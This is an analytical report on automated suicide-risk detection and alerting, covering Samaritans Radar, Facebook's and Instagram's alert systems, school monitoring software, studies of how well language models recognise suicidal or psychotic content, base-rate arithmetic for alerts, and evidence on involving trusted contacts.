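### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, which runs a crisis helpline, offered Radar as a free add-on to Twitter. People signed up in two steps on a website. A program then checked tweets from the accounts they followed for words and phrases on a list, including "help me" and "hate myself". If a tweet matched, the subscriber got an email with the tweet and a link to advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's worrying tweet.

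Suppose Ana had tweeted at three in the morning that she hated herself. Her brother might have received an email about it, and so might any other follower who had subscribed, including a man who was stalking her. Ana would not have known about either email. According to Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication*, the website told subscribers at the start that the people they followed would not be notified. A former Samaritans volunteer quoted by Responsible Data (2016) asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" The volunteer also doubted that people would keep tweeting about their mental health if they knew that each such tweet might set off an alert.

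Sophie Borromeo, the charity's director of communications, replied that subscribers "would have sight of the information anyway". That was true, but it didn't answer the objection, because Radar was designed to make the tweets more visible. Subscribers could easily miss a tweet posted at three in the morning if hundreds of others had followed it by breakfast. Radar picked it out and sent it to them, which helped bullies as much as family members.

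The evidence behind Radar was also weak. Samaritans relied on a 2013 study that found an association between rates of at-risk tweeting and suicide rates. Such an association can hold across a population even if most people who tweet "hate myself" are in no danger.

Opposition to Samaritans Radar began among Twitter users with experience of mental illness and spread to specialists in other fields, leading to blog posts, press coverage and a petition. TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* describes the legal complaint that the app seemed certain to process sensitive personal data without consent, and that even the charity wasn't sure who the data controller was, the organisation legally responsible for the data. Samaritans argued that exemptions would probably apply anyway because vital interests were at stake.

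Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. The charity initially meant to repair the app. Lee (2014), in *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, quotes its plan to test changes that would make the app as safe and effective as possible for subscribers and their followers. In March 2015 Samaritans closed Radar for good and deleted all the data.

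### How Facebook finds a suicidal post

Facebook didn't ask the people who wrote posts for consent either, but trained employees reviewed what its program found before anyone outside the company was alerted. For years it had let people report a friend's post that worried them. In 2017 it began using machine learning to find such posts itself.

Facebook's engineers found that keywords weren't enough to identify suicidal posts, because people also say they want to kill themselves over homework. They turned to a classifier, which learns from examples of what it should catch and what it should ignore. The company had relatively few suicidal posts to train it on and many ordinary ones, most of which were little help with the difficult cases. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes how the team collected better examples of what to ignore, using posts that users had reported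 as suicidal but reviewers had judged harmless. These were full of the jokes and exaggerations that earlier versions had wrongly flagged.

As Card described it in 2018, the system worked in four steps:

1. Classifiers score the post and the comments beneath it by their similarity to confirmed cases. "Tell me where you are" tends to appear under more urgent posts than "Call anytime".
2. A second program combines these scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week, since experts regard the early morning and Sundays as common times for suicidal thoughts. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, a method known as a random forest.
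3. A trained employee reads any post that the system flags and decides whether the author is at risk.
4. If so, the author sees helpline numbers and prompts to contact a friend. In serious cases Facebook may ask the local authorities for a welfare check.

Friends take part mainly because they can see the post. Facebook offers anyone worried about the post ways to contact its author, including suggested wording for a message. The company itself refers cases to emergency services and local support organisations, and its published process has no step for choosing and alerting a friend.

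The operator of an AI assistant couldn't copy all of this. Other users can't see Ana's conversation, so nobody comments "Tell me where you are" underneath it. But the assistant can ask her a direct question, which Facebook's classifier couldn't do.

### From 100 referrals a month to 19,000 a year

Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, reported more than 100 welfare checks in one month that began with automated detection. Card put the total at "over 1,000" by September 2018. Two months later, a Facebook representative told NPR of 3,500 reports in the past year, or about ten a day (MPR News, *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018). The two later figures are hard to reconcile, so either Card's was out of date or they count different things.

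Meta, Facebook's parent company, reports making more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025 over posts on Facebook and Instagram, or about 52 a day. The increase from 3,500 may partly reflect a change in what the company counts. The earlier figure left out cases that began with a report from another user, and Meta doesn't say whether the 2025 figure also leaves them out.

Either way, the threshold for a referral must be very high. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week had explicit suicidal conversations. If it had referred each of them, it would have passed Meta's annual total of referrals in less than three hours.

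The number of referrals also doesn't show how many people were rescued. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", according to Advisory Board (2019), but a count of calls to the police can't establish that. The New York Times obtained four police reports and concluded that the programme didn't always work as intended. Four reports are too few to calculate an error rate, but Facebook had published none. Meta states that its calls to emergency services have saved lives, but gives no estimate of how many. The claim is plausible, since some of the people it reports are surely in danger.

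Outside researchers asked for better evidence early on. In 2019, CBS News reported that the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including review by outside experts and informed consent. The legal scholar Mason Marks thought they had understated the danger. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019), he warned that a prediction could lead to a user being searched, detained, or treated in hospital against their will. A reply to Marks in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* called his core argument "misguided and alarmist" and Facebook's system "magnificent", but also called for efficacy data based on actual suicides. A later scoping review, *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, still listed the system's effect on suicide rates as a question for large, well-designed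 studies.

A randomised trial that withheld welfare checks from people who seemed about to die would be hard to defend. But Facebook introduced its system in different countries at different times, so researchers could have compared what happened before and after each launch. The comparison would be rough, because suicide is rare and many other things change from year to year, but it would be better evidence than a count of phone calls.

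### The version without help

Facebook excluded the European Union from the start, saying that EU law restricts the collection of personal health details. In early 2019 it presented a plan for an expanded system to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. Algorithms would monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram, and the company would pass the details of users at risk to police and voluntary organisations.

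Under European law, a company needs a specific exemption to process "special category" data, which includes information about health. Facebook relied on the public interest exemption. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) records concerns about the plan's lawful basis and safeguards. During the assessment, Facebook agreed to a suggestion that it consult public health authorities across Europe before going ahead, but the pandemic then occupied those authorities. Late in 2020 the company proposed using the tool only to moderate content, and the regulator had no significant concerns about that.

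In *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, Mosseri (2020) explains that under the compromise, the system could now keep a suspect post out of recommendations in the EU, and delete it if the system was very confident that it broke the rules. But it could not send the post to an employee who might get help to its author, so someone's last message could be deleted without anybody calling them. These measures protected other users from harmful material. However, Daniel Reidenberg, who directs the suicide-prevention group Save.org, warns on Meta's *Suicide prevention* page that when a platform removes someone's expression of pain, it can miss a chance to save that person's life.

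The loss was probably large, since in the United States the technology had flagged more than 80% of the accounts that Instagram referred to local organisations and emergency services between August and October 2020. Britain got the full process in April 2022, after Meta had talked to the British health department and data protection regulator, but the EU still didn't have it then. On its current page, Meta says only that the technology brings help to people "in many countries". Meta's plan to contact emergency services about conversations with Meta AI will probably raise the same legal question in the EU, and a private chat is a harder case than a post written for friends to read.

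### Instagram's alerts about searches

In February 2026 Meta, which had been alerting emergency services about posts, turned to alerting parents about their teenagers' Instagram searches. *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) lists the triggers: words such as "suicide" and "self-harm", phrases that promote either, and phrases suggesting that a teenager wants to hurt themselves. A search counts even if Instagram blocks the results. The alert goes out after "a few searches within a short period of time", but Meta hasn't published how many searches or how short a period.

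Keeping the threshold vague makes it harder for a teenager to stay just below it, but it also means parents can't tell what it means when they get no alert. A boy who searches once may be in more danger than a girl who searches five times because she is afraid for a friend, yet only the girl's parents would get an alert. Meta concedes that it will send some alerts without real cause.

Parents get the alert by email, text message or WhatsApp, and in the app. When opened, it explains that their child has repeatedly tried to search for such terms and offers expert advice on how to talk about it. Meta told both the parents and the teenagers enrolled in supervision about the alerts before switching them on, which Samaritans had never done for the people it monitored. Meta's announcement of these alerts doesn't mention a human check of individual alerts, though its later announcement about chats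 with Meta AI does.

The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, expanded to the EU, Brazil and India in May, and reached all supervising parents by 13 August. By late October, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described Meta's alerts to parents as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

British charities opposed the alerts from the first day. The Molly Rose Foundation is named after Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 in 2017 after viewing suicide and self-harm material on Instagram and other platforms. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, said that "forced disclosures could do more harm than good" and that the alerts would leave parents panicked and badly prepared. Molly's father, Ian Russell, asked people to imagine getting a message at work saying that their child was thinking of ending their life (Capital FM's *Instagram to alert parents if teens search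 for self-harm and suicide content*).

Instagram's actual message is milder than the one Russell imagined, because it reports searches without saying what the child is thinking. A frightened parent may still read it as the message he imagined. Meta could find out whether a page of advice is enough to steady that parent by asking people who have received one.

Other critics thought that Meta was solving the wrong problem. Ged Flynn of the charity Papyrus said that parents want the platform to be safe in the first place, rather than a warning after their child has looked for harmful content. In the United States, Fairplay's *Statement on Instagram’s Suicide and Self-Harm Warnings* (2026) cited Meta's own research, in which 8.4% of teenagers said that Instagram had recommended self-harm content to them in the past week. The group, which campaigns against marketing to children, also accused Instagram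 of returning pro-suicide material in response to searches, though Meta says that its policy is to block such searches. These complaints are serious, but they aren't arguments against alerts, because Meta could fix its recommendations and also alert parents.

Fairplay objected to the alerts themselves because it regards keyword-based tools as particularly ineffective and wants protection for all children, including those whose parents don't use supervision. The second objection is hard to answer because the alerts go only to parents enrolled in the programme (Ortutay, 2026). Teenagers with inattentive parents are less likely to have supervised accounts, and perhaps more likely to need someone to notice that they are at risk. But if Meta alerted parents who had never enrolled, it would first have to identify them, and it would be sending messages into homes it knew nothing about.

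Commercial apps already go further than Instagram. MMGuardian, which parents install on a child's phone, continuously monitors text messages, web browsing and popular social media apps. It has flagged more than 1.5 million cases as potential imminent suicide risks. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, a study of parents who received such alerts, notes that the alerts have not been independently validated. The researchers had no access to the details of the algorithm, so they couldn't check how it identified risk.

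### What school software flagged

Many American schools use software such as Gaggle, GoGuardian Beacon and ManagedMethods to monitor what students write on school devices and accounts. The software looks for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide and notifies school officials. A student might then have to see an administrator or be referred to online counselling. In Lawrence, Kansas, a $162,000 contract for Gaggle covered homework, emails, photos and chats, according to a column in News From The States.

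The companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a district keeps its own count. An Associated Press analysis of the Lawrence school district's records, published in Fortune (2025), covered more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms set off by homework. Students in one photography class were sent to the principal's office over concerns that Gaggle had detected nudity.

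That leaves somewhat more than 400 alerts in ten months that officials considered real concerns. A district worried about its students may find this acceptable, particularly if most false alarms take up five minutes of a staff member's time. But the figures combine suicide with everything else the software looks for, so they don't show how well it recognises suicidal students. They also leave out the students it missed.

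In the school district of Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students between October 2023 and October 2024, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's School of Arts and Academics, it flagged roughly one in four. The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes a girl there named Bryn, who had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. The school's rate may be high because its students write more fiction. Fiction would set off false alerts on a larger scale for an AI assistant, since people often use assistants to write stories.

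Chele Pierce, a counsellor at another school in the district, defended even the false alarms because they gave her a reason to meet students she might not otherwise have met. This benefit depends on who receives the alert. Pierce works at the school and knows how to talk to a worried teenager. A false alarm that sends a student to her office is much less serious than one that sends a police officer to the student's home.

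Her example is also far from showing that the software prevents suicides. The Associated Press could not establish how the software affects students' safety in the long run, and no independent study appears to have shown that it reduces suicides or violence. Districts adopt such programs in different years, so researchers could at least compare how often students attempt suicide before and after adoption.

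The monitoring also creates records that can leak. When reporters from the Associated Press and The Seattle Times asked Vancouver's schools for information, the schools accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted student documents. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

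Current and former students in Lawrence, some of them high school journalists, sued the district over what they called unconstitutional spying. The district asked a federal court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using the monitoring software Gaggle. Smith reported in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district didn't mention switching to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring.

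### Why Radar fell and the others lasted

Radar let people sign themselves up to receive alerts about others, didn't tell the people it monitored, and sent its emails without anyone checking them. An alert system can last without getting all three of these right, as Facebook's has for nine years. Facebook's users don't choose who is alerted about them, and they never gave the specific consent that Barnett and Torous wanted.

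Facebook did have a reviewer, and its referrals went to people whose job was to help, so a stalker couldn't sign up to receive them. For someone like Ana, who receives an alert probably matters more than how accurate the program is. A correct alert could put her in danger if it went to a violent former partner, while a false alarm sent to a kind brother would be embarrassing.

Instagram's search alerts go to a parent who already supervises the teenager's account, and the teenager knows about them. Meta doesn't say that anyone reviews the alerts. Critics have called them clumsy and said they shift the burden to parents, but few have objected to secrecy, which was a major reason Radar failed.

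However, a system's survival is a poor test of whether the people it monitors accept it. Radar's critics could organise on the network it scanned, and the charity behind it depended on their goodwill. A Facebook user whose posts never reach a reviewer has little reason to think about the classifier. Students in Lawrence did object, but the district was the customer, and it replaced one monitoring program with another.

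OpenAI's Trusted Contact does well on all three counts, but the former volunteer's doubt about Radar applies even more strongly to it. Ana knows that her brother may hear about her worst nights, so she might tell ChatGPT less.

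## How reliably can a system tell that a user is in danger?

When Ana writes that she will end her life tonight, a program can recognise that she has said she is suicidal, judge how urgent her situation is, or predict whether she will attempt suicide. Language models are now good at recognition and less good at judging urgency, and nobody is good at prediction. An operator would alert her brother because she might attempt suicide, but it can base that decision only on what she writes.

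Two measures describe how well a system detects that a user is in danger. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag.

### Explicit statements, hints and jokes

Explicit statements are the easiest to recognise. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a mental health chatbot with clinicians on call. A language model reads each conversation after it ends and alerts the clinicians if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts. In a test on conversations labelled by four clinical experts, it flagged all 58 in which someone was actively suicidal (100% sensitivity) and raised two false alarms in 309 harmless ones (99.4% specificity).

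The test was easier than real use because the harmless set excluded conversations with milder warning signs. The test was also small. To show that a detector has a specificity of 99.9%, testers would need about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. For an operator that monitors a million users a week, a specificity of 99.4% would produce roughly 6,000 false alarms a week, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%.

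Hints of danger are harder to detect than explicit statements. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, gives the example of a user who had been wondering about death lately, though not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. The data may be part of the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that existing datasets come mainly from public forums such as Reddit, where people write to get help. Someone who confides in a chatbot may be much vaguer.

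In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of statement. They wrote twelve conversations of five user messages each. The user became openly suicidal in four, showed indirect or contradictory signs in four, and was very distressed but not suicidal in four. They typed the messages into ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, in July and August 2026.

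In ordinary back-and-forth conversations, the assistants explicitly recognised a risk of suicide or self-harm in 71% of the replies where experts thought they should. They also saw such a risk in 18% of their replies to users who were only distressed. When the researchers put all of a user's messages into one prompt, with an instruction to consider them together, recognition rose to 85% and false recognition to 22%. An operator could get a similar effect from a separate program that reads the whole conversation at once, as Sona's does. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test used only twelve invented conversations, and ChatGPT urged real-world help in time about as often with either method.

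Fiction and dark humour cause false alarms. A crime novelist may want help with a character's farewell letter, and a student may joke that his exams make him want to die. Facebook's engineers reduced such mistakes by training their classifier on jokes that reviewers had cleared, but there are few good measurements of how often AI assistants make them. The operator can't ignore everything that looks like a story, because a user in danger could attribute their own plans to a character.

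An assistant can clear up some of these doubts by asking, but Liu and colleagues found that the assistants often didn't. In ordinary conversations, they asked directly about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety in only 27 of the 48 replies that called for it.

Most of this evidence is in English. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a systematic review of 25 studies, calls for data from more languages and cultures. Some results in other languages are encouraging. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a Portuguese detector as strong, but also notes that most evaluations don't report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds a clinician could use. OpenAI offers Trusted Contact in South Korea but doesn't appear to have published how well its monitoring works in Korean.

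### Long conversations

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models and eight clinicians could pick out suicidal statements in conversations. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, at points ranging from the start to after 200 speaker turns. They scored the models and clinicians by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector catches most real cases and raises few false alarms.

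Models in every family got worse as the conversation grew longer, while the clinicians stayed at 0.86, but eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions recovered most of what the best models had lost in the therapy transcripts, though much less when the preceding text was adversarial. So length alone isn't a good reason to prefer human readers, at least for this narrow task.

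OpenAI has been working on the same weakness. Its May 2026 post on recognising context in sensitive conversations reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. The post doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests were deliberately difficult, and they scored ChatGPT's replies, not the monitoring that leads to alerts.

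In more than 4,000 evaluations, the "safety summaries" that link separate conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here because a summary that wrongly records that Ana has made a plan can affect how ChatGPT treats her in a later conversation.

Ben's six weeks are a harder test than any of these. The viewpoint article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that a person can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, by sleeping less, withdrawing from other people and narrowing their attention to the chatbot. Tests that score the end of a short scripted dialogue will miss this kind of decline. *DistressBench* (2026) is a large set of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. In it, 419 conversations have more than one user message, and 416 of those have exactly three.

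### Delusions and mania

Researchers have tested models on signs of psychosis, but mostly with material that is easier to read than Ben's chats. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on partial transcripts of the interviews that specialists use to find people at high risk of psychosis. The most accurate model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a sensitivity of 93% but a specificity of only 58%. Experts examined the 15 cases in which its scores were furthest off and found that in about half, it had treated normal experiences, such as mistrust after something bad had happened, as symptoms. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

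Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, used three models to detect delusional content in diaries that people with persecutory thoughts had recorded on their phones. The models' majority vote on whether each diary contained such content reached an F1 of 0.87. However, the correct answers were themselves uncertain, because the two clinical psychologists who labelled the diaries agreed on this question only 62% of the time before an adjudicator settled their differences.

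A classifier that scores well in a study can still be wrong about most of the users it flags. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier to pick out Reddit posts with delusion-related language. It caught 88% of them, and 94% of its flags were correct. But the researchers had drawn equal numbers of candidate posts from each group, whereas OpenAI estimates that only 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The published scores imply a specificity between 94% and 98%, so if the classifier judged one text from each ChatGPT user, only about 1% to 3% of its flags would be correct.

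Mania on its own has had less attention. Someone like Ben may not mention his health, because he wants to talk about the mission.

### How urgent is it?

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested each chatbot on 112 invented psychiatric cases. For each case, the chatbot had to choose immediate help, help within 24 to 48 hours, help within a week or routine care. Each case gave all the relevant facts in a single message, which real users rarely do.

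The chatbots missed 5.5% of the emergencies, and in each of those cases they still recommended help within 48 hours. Nearly all their other errors were too cautious. Of the cases that could wait a day or two, they treated 48% as emergencies. They correctly judged only a fifth of the cases that could wait a week.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to exaggerate more. Most of them ranked the cases in roughly the right order but set the thresholds between categories in the wrong places. Adjusting each chatbot's thresholds improved accuracy without causing them to miss more emergencies. An operator could therefore fix part of the problem by setting thresholds carefully, without a better model.

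The 23 missed emergencies suggest that chatbots could also miss the danger to someone like Ben. The chatbots often identified that a person was getting much worse, but didn't treat this as an emergency because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't currently violent. They also reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so an operator couldn't have found these errors by rechecking only low-confidence answers.

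### Fifty years of trying to predict suicide

A system that recognises a suicidal statement still cannot reliably predict what the person who wrote it will do. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous half-century. It found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models. Most ranked patients fairly well by risk, but for most of the models of suicide deaths, at most about one in 100 patients labelled high-risk went on to die by suicide.

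Machine learning does not yet reliably identify people at risk of suicide or self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms had a specificity of 93% to 95% but a sensitivity of about 45%, so they labelled as low-risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm. Of the patients they labelled high-risk, about 6% died by suicide and 17% were treated for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening.

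Other reviews are more favourable. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (2024) found that, on average, 41% of positive results were correct. This figure, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people in the sample who have the outcome.

Two studies in Spittal and colleagues' review show how heavily the share of correct positive results depends on how common the outcome is in the sample. In an American sample from 2017, 63% of the patients had attempted suicide, and 80% of the algorithm's positive results were correct. In a Korean general-population sample from 2020, 0.1% had died by suicide, and only 0.3% of the positive results were correct. Yet a positive result from the Korean algorithm was stronger evidence, because it multiplied the odds of the outcome by 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the American one. This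 multiplier, called the positive likelihood ratio, is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm wrongly flags.

Most of these algorithms use hospital or insurance records and predict months ahead. Ana's message is more recent and far more direct than those records, so a system that has it should be able to do better. To find out how much better, researchers would have to follow a large group of chatbot users and record who attempts suicide, and no such study appears to exist.

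### A million users and a hundred attempts

Suppose that a million adults have enrolled in a feature like Trusted Contact and that 100 of them will attempt suicide this week. A classifier flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is a specificity of 99.9%. It would raise 80 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct (its positive predictive value). With a specificity of 99%, it would raise about 10,000 false alerts, and less than 1% of its alerts would be correct.

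Now suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation, and pass on 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.

| Illustrative system | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% specificity | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% specificity | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% specificity, then reviewers | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 99% specificity, then reviewers | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |

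These inputs are illustrative, but the base rate is realistic. In the 2023 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 0.6% of adults reported having attempted suicide in the past year. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 115 people per million each week. Enrolled users could well be at higher risk than the average adult. With 500 attempts a week instead of 100, the share of correct alerts in the first row would rise from 7% to 29%.

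The accuracy assumed for the classifier, however, is generous. Its positive likelihood ratio is 800, while the pooled ratios in Spittal and colleagues' review were between 6.5 and 9.9. At a ratio of 10, only one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit suicidal signs, which would be 1,500 of the million. If an operator sent an alert for each of them, fewer than 7% of the alerts would be for someone who attempts suicide, even if all 100 people who attempt it were among the 1,500. To do better, the operator would have to predict which of the people who write openly about suicide are about to act, a problem researchers haven't solved.

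Some of the 100 will write nothing about being in danger. In the second phase of the Sona study, 133 of 650 participants reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire at the start, but the detector raised only 50 alerts from conversations during the study. Clinicians checked the available conversations of participants with a positive questionnaire or an alert and found no active case that the detector had missed. Most of the people who reported these thoughts on the questionnaire had therefore probably not mentioned them to the chatbot, so a better classifier wouldn't have helped.

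### When is an alert worth sending?

A positive predictive value of 7% sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a particular alert is correct, *B* the net benefit of a correct alert, and *C* the cost of a false one. Sending the alert brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The operator should send it if the benefit is larger:

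*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a correct alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, alerts do more good than harm on average when more than 1 in 21, or about 5%, are correct. The system whose alerts are correct 7% of the time passes that threshold. The system whose alerts are correct 0.8% of the time would do more good than harm only if a correct alert did at least 125 times as much good as a false one does harm.

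The rule applies to each case, not just to the average. A batch of alerts that is right 7% of the time may contain some people with a 40% risk and many with a 1% risk. The operator should alert the contacts of the first group but not the second. This requires probabilities that match real outcomes, and the overconfident chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study suggest that an operator can't get these just by asking the model.

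*B* also depends on the contact. If half of all contacts never see the message, a correct alert is worth half as much on average, and the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%.

The less harm or expense an unnecessary response causes, the lower its threshold can be. Offering a helpline number does very little harm to a user who doesn't need it, so an assistant can reasonably do so at a very low *p*. A message to Ana's brother needs stronger evidence. In a simulation by Spittal and colleagues, follow-up calls to patients were cost-effective even if the test caught only 17% of future cases, at a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the test had to catch 36%. An operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each response.

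### What counts as a false alarm?

In the example, an alert counts as false if the person doesn't attempt suicide that week. By that standard, an alert about Ana would be false even if she was in despair, had a plan and was glad when her brother rang. It would also be false if she had been about to act and his call stopped her.

The Sona study shows how much a system's measured reliability depends on the definition of danger. When an alert came in, a clinician tried to contact the participant and ask a standard set of questions about suicide. In the second phase, clinicians completed 71 of these assessments. In 30 of them, the person answered no to every question. In 40, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts. In the remaining one, the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment.

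About 1% of the alerts were correct when counting only people who were suicidal at the time of the call, and 58% were correct when counting anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. The second definition is probably too broad for an alert to a relative, since it includes people whose only attempt was many years ago. Most of the assessments also followed a questionnaire answer. More than half of the participants with alerts were never reached by clinicians, and they may have been better or worse off than those who were.

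OpenAI's message to contacts describes only what the user discussed and doesn't predict a suicide attempt, so it can be accurate even if the user was never going to act. OpenAI could therefore report a high accuracy rate without showing that it had found the people in the most danger. An operator that publishes an accuracy figure should state what it counted as correct.

### What reviewers can and can't add

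In the worked example, reviewers raise the share of correct alerts from 7% to 42%, a bigger gain than most classifier improvements would bring. This optimistically assumes that reviewers are good at telling true alerts from false ones. A reviewer reads the same words as the classifier, and the false alerts that reach her are the ones that looked most like real danger. If she passes 80% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones, only 18% of the alerts she passes are correct.

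Experts often disagree about such cases. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, 50 clinicians rated the urgency of the invented cases, and any two who rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, mental health experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable. Judging a reply is different from judging whether the user is in danger, but not obviously easier. *DistressBench* also reports that clinicians' safety ratings of individual turns were unreliable.

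At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing 1,080 flagged users a week would take 180 hours, or about five full-time reviewers for every million people enrolled. At 99% specificity, it would take more than 40 reviewers. Most of the conversations they read would be false alarms, and reviewers who expect a false alarm may mistake real danger for one. OpenAI also needs enough reviewers overnight to meet its target of less than an hour.

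An operator might use a second AI model to reduce this workload. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the models should judge separately. When two models debated the diaries they had disagreed about, the results got worse. In one case, a model that had correctly identified a persecutory belief changed its answer after the other model gave a more elaborate argument. A simple majority vote among three models worked better than debate.

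A second model can't find out what Ana left out, and neither can a reviewer who only reads. Sona's clinicians learned by asking that many of the people behind the alerts were not suicidal. But asking doesn't always show whether someone is in danger. The one participant who was having suicidal thoughts at the time texted a clinician about concrete plans, and later denied any suicidal intent when the police came to the door.

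## Does bringing in a trusted person help someone in crisis?

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers judge Ana's conversation correctly and send the alert. It can help her only if five more things happen:

1. The message arrives. OpenAI could count failed deliveries, but it doesn't appear to have published any figures.
2. Her brother reads it in time. There appears to be no published evidence on how quickly contacts open these messages.
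3. He knows what to do. Researchers have tested programmes that train the people a patient chooses, but Ana's brother has only OpenAI's advice to go on.
4. He reaches her. This is harder than it sounds. In the study of the chatbot Sona, clinicians never reached more than half of the participants with alerts. Her brother may do better, since Ana knows his number and he may have a key to her flat.
5. Talking to him helps her. Most of the relevant research is about this step.

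If each of the five steps worked 80% of the time once the one before it had worked, the alert would help in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). ChatGPT allows only one contact, but naming more would make the second step more reliable. If each contact independently had a 60% chance of seeing the message in time, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of three would see it.

No published study appears to have tested whether an alert from an AI assistant to a trusted contact helps the user. Recent research on chatbots and suicide has focused on the conversation itself. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks an automated safety test for chatbots against human judgement, and *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines what happens after a suicidal user declines a suggestion to get help.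 The best evidence on involving other people comes from hospitals, which prepare everyone involved much more thoroughly than OpenAI does.

### Adults chosen by suicidal teenagers

The closest precedent is the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital. Each teenager names people they would like support from, and staff invite and train those people.

The first trial, *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*, randomly assigned 289 teenagers to usual treatment with or without the programme. After six months, the programme had made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls in the programme reported a larger drop in suicidal thoughts than girls who received only usual treatment, but a benefit found in only one subgroup is often due to chance.

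For the second version, the researchers shortened the programme to three months and let the teenagers choose only adults, not peers. They enrolled 448 people aged 13 to 17 who had recently attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts. According to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, the chosen adults attended a session of about an hour on the teenager's problems and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, the available emergency services and ways of talking to the teenager. Mental health professionals then phoned the adults every week and encouraged them to see or call the teenager just as often.

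The teenagers in the programme had fewer suicidal thoughts after six weeks, but this benefit had disappeared by twelve months. The programme had no effect on suicide attempts.

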